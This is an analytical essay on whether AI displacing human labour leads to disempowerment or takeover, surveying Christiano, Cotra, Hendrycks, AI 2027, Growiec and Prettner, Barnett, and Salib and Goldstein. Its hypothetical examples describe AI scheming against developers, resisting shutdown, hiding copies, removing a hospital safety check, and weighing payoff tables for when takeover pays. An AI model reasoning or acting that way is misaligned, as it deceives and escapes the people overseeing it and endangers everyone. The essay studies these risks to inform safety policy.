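Davidson accepts that AI could leave most people powerless while a few owners and officials stay in charge, even without anyone plotting a coup. He doubts that those few would lose their power too. He argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in control. He guesses that total disempowerment even with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He describes his notes as "very rough" and gives no calculation for the figure.

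His main argument is that perhaps dozens of people run the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment were solved, they could ask honest, superintelligent advisers whether they were about to lose everything. If the answer was yes, they would have every reason to make a deal with one another.

The reply, apparently Kulveit's, is that AI may be aligned with institutions instead of the people who nominally run them. If the US government's AI systems served the government as a whole, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed, and no individual would have real power. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and both citizens and the rest of the state would fight that. An institution can therefore have perfectly obedient AI and still neglect people if its aims don't match theirs well. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual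 Disempowerment from AI* similarly suggests that the people building AI at the labs may be wrong about which "we" it will serve.

Davidson wasn't persuaded. He asked who would set up the systems to override the heads of government, and why those leaders wouldn't notice and change the settings. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. The first objection can be answered if no one person controls the settings, as is often the case in large bureaucracies. The second is harder to answer, and the answer would depend on whether an institution's AI learned the institution's stated purposes or its actual incentives.

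Another commenter disputed the comparison with kings. Kulveit had pointed out that much of the British state still acts in the monarch's name, although the monarch has little real power. The commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power gently or unnoticed. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. A closer parallel would be AI overthrowing some governments by force while others surrendered peacefully, which would make the example one of takeover rather than displacement.

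Leaders could still give up control knowingly. A commenter defending the paper suggested that some would accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI do as it liked. If enough of them took the deal, others would have to follow or lose their position sooner. Davidson thought this involved misalignment, because an owner could hand control to an AI that represented human interests. The commenter disagreed, saying that circumstances can force leaders to choose between power now and control later.

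This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. In the reply attributed to Kulveit, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. By that definition, a government's AI could be aligned and still leave citizens with no say. If "aligned" instead means serving humanity's interests, then any AI that helps to disempower humanity is misaligned almost by definition, and Davidson's claim that the argument needs misalignment is nearly trivial. Davidson mostly means something in between, and says that if AI met Kulveit's standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking.

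Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the case. In his scenario, about 20 companies sell AI that doesn't seek power but is somewhat misaligned. Firms that use it outcompete those that don't. People adopt beliefs that justify handing more over to AI, and they prefer AI that plays down the danger. Most of the economy comes to serve goals that no human values. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he doubted that AI would stay somewhat misaligned without seeking power. Because millions of AI systems would be available to work on alignment, he thought people would probably either fix the problem or end up with AI that did seek power.

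### Shell games and flinches

Kulveit says that when he explains the argument, people often respond with what he calls a shell game, in which the solution always lies in some other system. When told that people may lose their economic power, they say the state will redistribute the money. When told that the state may stop needing its citizens, they say culture and democratic institutions will protect people. When told that culture may drift too, they turn to the economy or the government. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all three systems have relied on people being useful, so they may all fail for the same reason.

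*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for AI-run corporations and considers the objection that they would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies in part that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is a good reply to someone worried only about the economy, but Kulveit argues that votes may lose their effect once the state no longer needs voters.

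The charge has limits, because relying on the state is a mistake only if the state would fail. Many people who do no paid work, including most pensioners, still have votes and incomes. Their case suggests that institutions can protect people whose labour they don't need. It is weaker evidence about a society where nobody works, because today's pensioners have working children, and workers expect to retire.

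Kulveit's other pattern is the "flinch", in which people follow the argument partway, then return to a more familiar AI risk. Some of this may be ordinary disagreement. One reader said the scenario had seemed unlikely from the summary, and another wanted detailed examples of how it might unfold. But people do sometimes mistake the argument for one about takeover. Mowshowitz quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced, partly because it gave no real argument that AI systems would collude against humans. The paper's argument doesn't depend on collusion, because it describes what could happen to people even if the systems never cooperated.

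## The view that displacement leads to takeover

Kulveit and his co-authors describe a catastrophe in which no AI tries to seize anything. Other people expect that some AI would try, and that displacement would help it succeed. This causal claim has four steps:

1. Competition puts AI in charge of firms, infrastructure and weapons.
2. Some of these systems have goals that conflict with human control.
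3. People become less able to intervene.
4. The systems act against people, or resist when people try to take back what they ceded.

Displacement supports some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | What displacement supplies | What still needs its own argument |
|---|---|---|
| AI is in charge | This step is displacement | Why no law or treaty stops it |
| Some systems have conflicting goals | More systems, so more chances for one to go wrong | Why training or competition would produce such goals |
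| People can't intervene | Dependence, lost skills, automated police and armies | Why people who saw the danger wouldn't accept the cost of switching the systems off |
| The systems act or resist | The means and the opportunity | Why seizing control would suit them better than carrying on |

A labour market forecast can show that AI will be in charge, and it provides some evidence that people will struggle to intervene, but very little about what goals the systems will have. The main versions of the view differ mostly in how they account for those goals.

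### A whimper and a bang

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave one of the best-known versions of this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). Its two parts correspond roughly to displacement and takeover.

The first part is about what AI can learn by trial and error. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects AI to become much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they can't. Police forces would reduce complaints by hiding their failures and putting pressure on people who complain. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking that their money was changing the world. Any country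 that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People would gradually lose their influence over society, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper," perhaps without ever agreeing that something had gone wrong.

These systems fit the idea of displacement only loosely, because they manipulate and coerce people. But they do so to meet targets that people set, and none of them needs to have power as a goal.

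In the second part of Christiano's account, some systems do want influence. Like the systems Carlsmith worries about, they have a reason to pass their tests, so they may be hard to tell from systems that only want to do their job. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. They might be common, because influence is useful for many goals. But training changes a system gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any system is clever enough to gain influence by pretending to do so. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

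At first these systems gain influence by being useful. They make money for their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that officials consult them more often. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. The systems then have less reason to behave well, because their future influence depends more on who will be in control after a collapse than on pleasing institutions that may not survive it. Christiano thinks the collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, the disruption would push others into conditions they weren't trained for, and more would fail. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

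Displacement creates the dependence on AI that makes a takeover possible, but it doesn't create AI systems that seek influence. Without such systems, a chain of failures could still be a terrible accident. Christiano also worries that influence-seeking systems would remain powerful afterwards and that people couldn't get rid of them.

He doesn't think widespread displacement is necessary for takeover, either. If AI improved fast enough, he expects much the same problems to arise inside a single AI laboratory. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said he could drop almost any one of the factors he listed and some risk would remain. So in his view, displacement makes takeover more likely, but preventing displacement wouldn't rule takeover out.

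### Losing the ability to intervene

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could fail to reverse course even if they noticed the danger and tried. He imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees would together be much more powerful than humans and could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

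*AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022) argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated against us. Displacement could give them the numbers and resources, but it wouldn't make them coordinate. A hundred billion systems with different goals and owners might oppose one another as readily as they opposed people.

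People could also lose their ability to intervene before any AI resisted. Like Kulveit, Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, link people's political bargaining power to their work. They argue that people don't fight back together while they still have this power because workers who have already lost out fight alone, while those who will lose later wait to see what happens. Many digital artists waited in 2022, a year before image generators improved enough to take away much of their income.

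Park and Tegmark model a series of battles between a movement that wants AI only to assist workers and a movement that wants no such limits. Each movement divides its strength equally among its parts, and the odds in each battle depend on the strength of the two parts that meet. The first movement wins overall with probability

*q* = (1 − *r*ᵐ) / (1 − *r*ᵐ⁺ⁿ), where *r* = *sm*/*n*

Here *m* is the number of parts in the first movement, *n* is the number in the second, and *s* is how many times stronger the second movement is in total. If *r* is 1, *q* is *m*/(*m* + *n*). If the second movement is twice as strong and has two parts, the first wins a third of the time when it is united, but only about 6% of the time when it splits into four.

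These strengths are invented, and real coalitions don't divide so neatly. Still, the model gives one reason why people might fail to act in time even if most would benefit from acting. But both movements consist of humans, so the model supports the claim that people become less able to intervene, not that AI would take advantage of this.

### Where the motive comes from

The researcher Ajeya Cotra has written about both displacement and takeover. In *What we're doing here*, the first episode of the series Planned Obsolescence, she considers a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. On its own, this is an extreme form of displacement, in which humans can no longer compete with AI.

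Ajeya Cotra's argument for takeover starts with how AI is trained rather than with obsolescence. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes that path as training one large model on many difficult tasks, such as writing software and novels, and rewarding it according to human feedback. As the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner summarise her reasoning, this would by default produce a capable, forward-looking agent that tries to get as much reward as it can by any means. The agent would have this motive even if no one had lost a job, but obsolescence would give it more means of acting on it.

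Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could also give AI systems a motive for takeover. He argues that natural selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, and that AI agents will do both. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. Agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans may last longer than others. If he is right, displacement helps explain the systems' goals as well as their opportunities, because each time companies replace people with AI, they also choose which AI to copy.

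*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies the word "selfish" to AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI, because people then have less control. An AI can be selfish in this sense without intending to weaken anyone's control. An argument that competition favours selfish AI in this sense would equivocate if it then concluded that AI will turn on people to protect its own interests. Hendrycks's milder conclusion, that humanity could lose control of its future, doesn't require AI to have those interests, but a hostile takeover does.

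The outcome also depends on who does the selecting. Farmers have made cattle docile by breeding them for thousands of years. If buyers prefer obedient AI and can recognise it, competition should favour obedience. Hendrycks's argument is more convincing where buyers can't tell real obedience from a good imitation, or where a company profits from an agent that deceives other people. Even then, an agent that lies to regulators for its owner isn't necessarily disloyal to the owner.

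### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, follows these events month by month. It centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its models Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5. In one of the scenario's two endings, known as the race ending, humanity dies out.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI does most of OpenBrain's research by June 2027, and most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully. In July the company releases a cheap version of Agent-3, and employers almost stop hiring new programmers. Agent-3 is misaligned, because it is honest only about things its training could check, but it doesn't plot against anyone. Agent-4 arrives in September. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks much more than honesty, and it ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It understands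 that OpenBrain wants something else, and it is willing to scheme against the company.

OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this, but a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests and ignore OpenBrain's rules. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. By the end of 2027 it might be able to carry out a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps making itself useful.

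In 2028 the American AI persuades American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they give it a larger role in their own weapons programs. China's AI makes the same case about America in Beijing. Robot factories spread through special economic zones in both countries. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a single new system will replace them both. People believe the new system will serve both nations, but it serves the two AIs. In 2030 the new system decides humans are in its way and kills them with biological weapons.

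In AI 2027, AI starts to seize control, rather than just being given it, when Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is secretly loyal to Agent-4. It gets access to weapons only much later, as the last step. Before Agent-5, people had mostly given roles to systems that did what they were told. Afterwards they still give AI new roles without being forced to, but they do so because AI is deceiving them. A general who lets Agent-5 into the weapons programme is therefore ceding control even as Agent-5 seizes it.

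The turn to takeover depends on the premise that Agent-4's goals conflict with its developers' goals and that it will scheme to achieve them. Agent-3, by comparison, took people's work, and OpenBrain trusted it to monitor other systems, but it never tried to seize anything. The two models differ in their training and abilities, and nothing about the labour market explains why only Agent-4 turned on its developers.

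People cite *AI 2027* as an example of displacement leading to takeover, so its order of events is also surprising. It describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of staying in control, but most people become obsolete only after Agent-5 reaches the public in 2028. The displacement that lets Agent-4 succeed happens mainly inside OpenBrain, where no human can follow the research well enough to check what it is building. Mass displacement matters again near the end, because without robots the AIs would still need people to build their factories.

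This sequence is a reason to aim remedies at the laboratories. A law that protected jobs everywhere except in AI research would not restrict Agent-4's work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, has since proposed a remedy of this kind in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy for delaying superintelligence that he discussed on a Lawfare podcast.

One story can't show how likely these events are, and *AI 2027* presents itself as one of many possible futures. Its other ending is identical up to the committee's vote, after which OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The same amount of displacement can therefore lead to either ending.

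### Two reasons for one takeover

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives two reasons to expect an "AI takeover" once there is transformative AI, defined as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. The economic reason is that people and firms will hand their decisions over to AI in order to cut costs and keep up with competitors. The technological reason is that AI trained by current methods would try to take over, because power and resources would help it achieve its goals. In the terms used here, the first outcome is displacement and the second is takeover.

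Growiec and Prettner then combine the two reasons into a single probability. Their formula for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment is

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over by either route. *p*₃ is the chance that an AI that has taken over is misaligned, and *p*₄ is the chance that an aligned one can't correct its goals when circumstances change. If all four are 50%, the formula gives about 19%.

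Misalignment has its own term, *p*₃, so it doesn't follow that AI will harm people just because they have let it make decisions. To that extent, the reasoning distinguishes displacement from takeover. But *p*₃ should be very different for the two routes, because a system that people put in charge may or may not share their goals, while one that seizes control despite their resistance almost certainly doesn't.

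Suppose, using invented figures, that transformative AI is certain to arrive and aligned systems always stay aligned. There is a 40% chance that people cede control and a 10% chance that AI seizes it, so *p*₂ is 50%. A system that is ceded control has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and one that seizes control is certain to be. The chance of doom is 8% from ceding plus 10% from seizing, or 18%, which makes *p*₃ 36% (18% divided by 50%). Now suppose a treaty prevents ceding but does nothing about seizing. *p*₂ falls to 10%, and leaving *p*₃ at 36% would give a risk of under 4%. The real risk is 10%, because every remaining takeover is hostile and *p*₃ has therefore risen to 100%.

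If displacement leads to takeover, the treaty would also make AI less likely to seize control, since it would have fewer factories and weapons to use. A single probability can't represent that effect either, because it doesn't distinguish between humans ceding control and AI seizing it.

The paper's claim about growth also merges the two routes. Growiec and Prettner expect an economy to grow by about 1.75% a year if humans keep making the important decisions, which would double its size every 40 years. If AI made those decisions too, managers, politicians and generals would no longer slow everything down. Growth might then approach the 20–30% a year at which computing power has grown, and the economy could double in three or four years. They conclude that such explosive growth "requires AI takeover".

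In this argument, takeover means that AI makes the most important decisions *without people being able to interfere*, but explosive growth requires only that people don't interfere. A shareholder who could dismiss the board at any time but never does so doesn't slow the company down. The argument therefore needs another premise, that people who stop using their power to overrule AI will lose that power.

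Growiec and Prettner give two reasons to think that people who ceded control to AI couldn't take it back. AI's abilities would grow much faster than people's, and an AI in control wouldn't let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. The second reason belongs to the technological route, because it concerns what AI would want. Their economic route therefore relies on a premise about AI's motives to explain why the loss of control would be permanent. This isn't a confusion, because they defend the premise by arguing that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. But someone who rejected that argument could accept all their economics and still expect people to be able to take back control, at least for as long as people understood the systems well enough.

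### Where the chain can break

Growiec and Prettner's best case illustrates the main objection. In the outcome they call "cornucopia", AI makes all the important decisions, cares about the long-run flourishing of humanity, and corrects its goals as it learns more. People get richer very quickly and the AI poses no danger to them. Displacement has gone as far as it can, but it does not lead the AI to turn against anyone.

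People who expect displacement to lead to takeover mostly accept this. Christiano presents his two failures as what could happen if people don't solve the problem of getting AI to do what they intend. Hendrycks proposes ways to prevent the outcome he describes, including careful design of AI agents' motives and institutions that reward cooperation. They disagree with more optimistic people about whether AI will be aligned when people put it in charge, and whether it will stay aligned.

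Christiano's argument implies that good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI system is honest, because an influence-seeker could behave the same way for years, until people could no longer recover from a failure. This is a reason to stay cautious even if the systems running the power grid have caused no trouble, but it isn't a reason to expect that they will. How likely they are to cause trouble depends on how often training produces influence-seekers.

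Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI could start out aligned and later become dangerous. Its goals might shift when it modified itself or built a successor. People might also discover that something they had asked for was harmful, such as growth that released a pollutant whose effects took decades to appear. If the AI held on to its original goals, it would resist attempts to change course. On this argument, displacement could lead to takeover even if the systems were aligned when people put them in charge, but it still assumes that the AI would resist correction.

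Even a misaligned AI might not turn on people who had already given it most of what it wanted. Carlsmith's formula for when an AI would attempt takeover suggests that displacement has two opposing effects. It raises the chance that a takeover would succeed, because the AI controls more, but it also raises the value of not attempting one, because an AI with a larger role can achieve more peacefully.

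Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, after accounting for any dislike of the means, and a failed one at zero. While it has a minor job, it might have a 10% chance of success and a peaceful alternative worth 20. An attempt is worth only 10, so it keeps working. Once it runs the power grid and the army, its chance of success might be 90%, making an attempt worth 90. It would then attack if its peaceful alternative were worth 60, but not if it were worth 95.

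If people then decided to take the grid back and retrain the AI, the value to the AI of staying peaceful might fall from 95 to 5. Even a 10% chance of success would then be enough to make a takeover attempt worthwhile. On this reasoning, the most dangerous moment could be a late attempt to reverse displacement, when people threaten a misaligned system that already has the means to resist. Someone who accepts this has a reason to be careful about ceding control, even if the systems have little reason to attack while people leave them alone.

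*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario written in early 2026 with the AI Futures Project team, makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two close American rivals, and Agent-4 resists when the government orders its shutdown. The rivalry pushes all three companies to release agents that can do much of the work in software and other remote jobs, and unemployment jumps. One agent removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software to make it run faster, knowing that patients might receive overdoses, and four people in intensive care die.

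In this version, displacement also helps people defend themselves. The deaths and lost jobs cause protests, and Congress makes the companies submit their models for government testing. After further tests, the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. Christiano had said that people might not respond until they got a clear warning, and that if they were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized failure. The hospital deaths are the kind of warning he meant, and they result from putting AI to work before it could do anything worse.

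The warning still comes too late. Agent-4 expected to lose its position, so it had already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allied with China's leading AI. It later hides more copies in data centres around the world. It then considers whether to achieve its ambitions by killing or completely disempowering humanity, or by making a deal. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, the result is a treaty, enforced by a new superintelligence, that limits Agent-4 to a quarter of the resources in space and China's AI to half.

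## The view that a rich AI would rather trade than fight

The treaty in that scenario leaves two AIs with three-quarters of the resources in space. Some people think rational AI systems would look for a bargain like this long before fighting. They accept that AI may come to hold most of the world's wealth and power, but they expect it to do so lawfully, because an AI that can earn a great deal has less to gain by stealing. If they are right, the chance to get rich makes a violent takeover less likely, and people who infer takeover from displacement may have the relationship backwards.

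### Easy but not worthwhile

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, made this argument in July 2024 in a comment on Carlsmith's framework. An AI that wants paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and spend the income on paperclips. A takeover makes sense for the AI only if it expects to do better that way than by trading. War is wasteful, and everyone whose plans it would spoil, including other AIs, has a reason to resist. The plot might leak while the AI was recruiting allies, and if it failed, the AI could lose everything.

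Barnett's argument allows for AI being powerful. In the same discussion of Carlsmith's framework, he wrote that a takeover can be "both possible and easy without being rational". Similarly, a surgeon could easily shoplift her groceries, but she earns enough that it would be a poor use of her time.

Barnett also thinks that if powerful agents with different values always had a reason to conquer one another, as the usual argument for AI takeover implies, history would contain far more attempts at conquest. His own values differ at least partly from almost everyone else's, and the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. He expects any future war of conquest to be fought between mixed coalitions of humans and AIs.

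Erich Grunewald replied with the example of the Neanderthals. Violence had downsides for modern humans too, and they had no single leader and often fought one another, but they were still largely responsible for the Neanderthals' extinction. Barnett accepts that a less intelligent population *sometimes* dies out, but answered that the example doesn't show that a more intelligent one will acquire goals that lead to this by default. This is a fair answer to the view that takeover is nearly inevitable, but the risk could still be serious.

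Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out another weakness in the evidence from human peace in the comments on Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). Almost all humans badly want to fit into their culture, so they rarely put much effort into devising elaborate deceptions. If AI lacks this motive, peace would depend on incentives alone, and there is no clear case of that in human history.

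### A reason to strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein agree that trade could keep the peace, but not under present law. They treat humans and misaligned AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, and human attacks include switching an AI off or retraining it. The law currently treats an AI as its developer's property, and a developer has good reason to replace a system that pursues the wrong goals.

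They give these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and end up with 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if both had ignored each other. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

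The two sides couldn't solve the problem by signing a contract not to fight, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A ban on deleting AIs would be fragile, because it would make AIs better off at humans' expense and so tempt humans to repeal it. With some payoffs, the ban couldn't work at all. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, an AI that humans exploited would need more than 1,000 of that to prefer obedience to rebellion, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. Together they would need more than 4,000, which exceeds the total available.

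Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. The two sides can fight only once but can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than a successful attack would bring.

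### What the peace depends on

In this model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, regardless of how much it has already earned from trade. If attackers could keep their earlier earnings, past trade would not deter an attack. Peace would then last only if potential attackers always expected at least 1,667 more trades.

The model also leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But with enough discounting, no number of trades would suffice. If each trade counts for a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%.

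The same formula applies if *d* is the chance that trade ends after each exchange. With one trade a week, a 0.06% chance per trade comes to about 3% a year. An AI would do better to attack if it saw a greater yearly chance that human work would become worthless to it. The payoffs are invented, so 3% isn't a real estimate, and the billions of contracts that Salib and Goldstein imagine would make the condition for peace much easier to meet. But the example shows that peace depends on how long both sides expect trade to last.

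Whether an AI would rather trade than fight also depends on trust. Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from war, each should still attack if it expects the other to. Suppose trade would eventually bring each side 6,000, but a side that trades gets nothing if the other attacks. A side that attacks gets 5,000 if the other trades and 1,000 if both attack. The AI should then trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If trade would bring just 5,001, that limit falls to about 0.1%. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, before AI is dangerous, to show that humans intend to trade.

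Finally, the claim covers only AI of "moderate power". People can control a weaker system without giving it rights, and a much stronger one could win a conflict with almost no losses and would need nothing from anyone.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes conflict between humans less likely. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but the people involved couldn't replace their trading partners with cheap copies of themselves, as an AI might.

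### Which way displacement pushes

A simpler version of Carlsmith's condition shows what displacement does to Barnett's argument. An AI prefers takeover when

*pW* − *c* > *L*

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *W* is the prize, *c* is the cost of trying and *L* is what the AI would hold lawfully. The figures below are the author's own illustration, given as percentages of the world's resources, and the prize is always 100.

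| The AI's position | Chance of success | Cost | Value of takeover | Lawful holding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a minor role | 5% | 20 | −15 | 1 | Trade |
| Runs much of the economy and owns a good part of it | 60% | 20 | 40 | 30 | Takeover |
| Runs and owns nearly everything | 95% | 20 | 75 | 85 | Trade |
| Runs and owns nearly everything, and can win cheaply | 95% | 5 | 90 | 85 | Takeover |
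| Runs nearly everything but owns almost nothing | 95% | 20 | 75 | 1 | Takeover |

As in the earlier power grid example, displacement raises the AI's chance of success and, if AI can own property, increases what it lawfully owns. In this example, the danger is greatest partway through, when the AI is strong enough to have a good chance of winning but doesn't yet own enough to be satisfied. Once it owns 85% of everything, it would almost certainly win, but it would lose more in the war than the remaining 15% is worth. An AI that disliked risk would be more peaceful than the table suggests, because it is certain of its lawful holdings but not of victory.

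The peace between a rich AI and humans breaks down if economic displacement also lets the AI win a fight with few losses, perhaps because AI runs the army and people can do little damage. Davidson's answer to economic displacement was that people would still own the capital. But if AI does all the work and people own all the capital, a misaligned AI has no such reason to keep the peace, because it has no wealth of its own to lose by fighting.

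Granting AI property rights, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would give it a stake in peace and so make takeover less likely. But it could also make displacement more complete, because it would supply the premise that Davidson found missing from the case for gradual disempowerment, that AI will end up owning capital.

But legal rights might not make AI rich. In a comment on Barnett's *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Lukas Finnveden argued, much as Davidson does, that competition among AI workers would push their wages down to the cost of running them. Humans start with all the wealth, so AI would have no obvious way to catch up. If he is right, the AI would stay in the last row of the table even with legal rights.

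### Why a good deal might not last

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with any deal that gave each of them more than that. *Freeing Thucydides* applies the same reasoning, which comes from the political scientist James Fearon, to unequal opponents. Even a country that is almost sure to win should prefer a settlement, because the terms can reflect its strength without the losses of a war.

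The terms of a settlement could be bad for the weaker side. If displacement raised the AI's chance of winning a war to 90%, the AI could expect 72% of the total from fighting and humans could expect 8%. Any settlement that both sides preferred to war would then leave humans with between 8% and 28%. Even if there were never a war, people would have much less than before the displacement.

People who saw this coming might fight now rather than wait, because they can expect 40% from fighting now but only 28% later. The AI could promise them half forever, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger.

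Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, calls this a power shift and argues that it makes war between humans and AI relatively likely. He gives two other reasons. The two sides may disagree about who would win, because AI's abilities are hard to measure. They may also find it harder than human enemies do to agree on limits, such as sparing cities or stopping at a border, because AIs may have no cities or territory of their own. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI's abilities, and perhaps giving AIs territory or a part in democratic government. He also co-wrote the most detailed case for peace through trade, so his doubts about how easily peace would come deserve some weight.

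The best reply to the problem of power shifts is that trade makes everyone richer. If the economy doubles while people wait, a 28% share of it will be worth 56% of today's economy, which is better than fighting now for a 40% share. But this reply holds only if people share in the growth, and by then AI may have little need for them.

### When human work is worth nothing

Salib and Goldstein accept that if people had nothing to offer, an AI's best strategy would again be to seize what they own. Trade in existing resources lasts only until those resources reach whoever values them most. After that, peace in their model depends on the value of human labour. Displacement lowers that value, so the process that makes AI rich could also remove its reason to keep trading.

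*AGI and war* describes the same problem between countries. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do. If the United States could run enough copies of its AGI to replace Mexico's population, it could annex Mexico, kill everyone there, and keep the benefits of trade while gaining the country's natural resources. Trade would no longer protect the Mexicans, because the AGI copies could supply whatever they sold.

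Salib and Goldstein's answer is comparative advantage. Like Yudkowsky, they accept that it doesn't guarantee people a living, but they explain when it could provide one. In their example, Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty even though Betty is slower, because half an hour of Alice's own time is worth $500.

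An AI can copy itself, so it isn't short of time as Alice is, and is more likely to run short of computer chips or electricity. If chips are scarce, it makes sense for the AI to pay people to maintain the servers, because human brains don't use chips. If energy is scarce, people are rivals, because they need it to live and the AI could use it more productively. Salib and Goldstein say the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. Two AIs with the same abilities and goals could therefore treat people very differently, depending on which resource ran short.

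They hope a very capable AI would end the energy shortage by helping to build fusion reactors. But something else that people need, such as farmland, might then become the scarce resource. They also suggest laws to slow AI's progress at tasks people do better, and a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked.

The threat to chip production would mean an AI had more to lose from war, and that alone could be enough to deter it, even though the threat wouldn't make human work any more valuable. In the table, an AI that owns 85% of everything leaves the rest alone even if people do nothing useful for it. Barnett's argument, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, can therefore still hold once human labour is no longer useful, but only if people, or other AIs, can still make the AI lose heavily from theft.

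### A bargain that leaves humans out

Barnett supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal and argues that AIs with legal rights would have less reason to deceive people or rebel. Byrnes compared this to stopping burglary by giving burglars the money. An AI that doesn't care about people may still gain from breaking the law, whatever the law allows.

Barnett replied that the law doesn't need to remove every temptation. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would get more of them if it kept buying them openly than if a court had it shut down for fraud. He accepts that the law wouldn't deter an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but thinks few AIs would be like that.

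Byrnes answered with the example of an AI that could double its wealth if the people it did business with died in a pandemic, and that had a 40% chance of being caught if it started one. The AI wouldn't want a pandemic for its own sake, but it might still risk starting one. Negotiation wouldn't help much, because the "deal" would be extortion, and the AI or another one could demand more money five minutes later.

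He also argued that AIs that don't care about humans could all gain by agreeing to wipe us out and divide our property. Fearon argued that rational parties prefer a bargain to a war, but here the AIs would be bargaining with one another at people's expense. One human precedent is the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where European powers settled rules for claiming territory in Africa without fighting one another, and no African ruler took part.

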